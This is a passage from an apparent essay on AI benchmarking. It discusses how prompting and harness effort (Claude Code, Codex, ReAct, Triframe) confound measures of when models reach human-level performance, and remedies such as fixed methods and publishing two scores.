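Others argue that when AI reaches human level on a task tracks how hard people work at using the models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's practical abilities changed dramatically between April and December 2025, and that much of the change came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. The author had assumed that METR never tested those harnesses, and was surprised by the result on learning that it had. The post's claim and METR's result could both be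 true. If a harness mainly helps programmers work with a model, it would raise what people get done without raising what the model does alone, and it would narrow the gap in use that OpenAI describes.

Effort on prompting and tools determines when some models reach human-level results, as it did with Medprompt and the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. But it does little for a model that lacks the ability. Chess notation did not help text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought prompting made most small models worse, and 35 releases of Qwen Code left its model's results about where they had been. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often gain more from these methods. Better models therefore make the effort more productive, and measured progress cannot be divided neatly between effort and better models.

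The speed of crossing is most informative when researchers use the same prompt, harness and budget for every model, at both ends of the interval. In the invented example, any method held fixed in this way gives the correct answer of 12 months, whether or not it includes the prompt.

Fixed methods can become outdated, as ARC Prize's basic harness did. A method that suits older models better than newer ones makes progress look slower than it is. Tests also run out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks, moved to new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of many older models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the trend looked slightly different. METR's method also varied between models. It used ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and early measurements suggested that each model did better that way.

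Publishing two scores, as ARC Prize now does, is one remedy. Rerunning older models whenever someone finds a better method would also help, because it would show how much of a jump came from the method. Davidson and colleagues also propose tracking how the gain from the best available methods grows each year, so that researchers could compare it with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI still lists the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem in the field.
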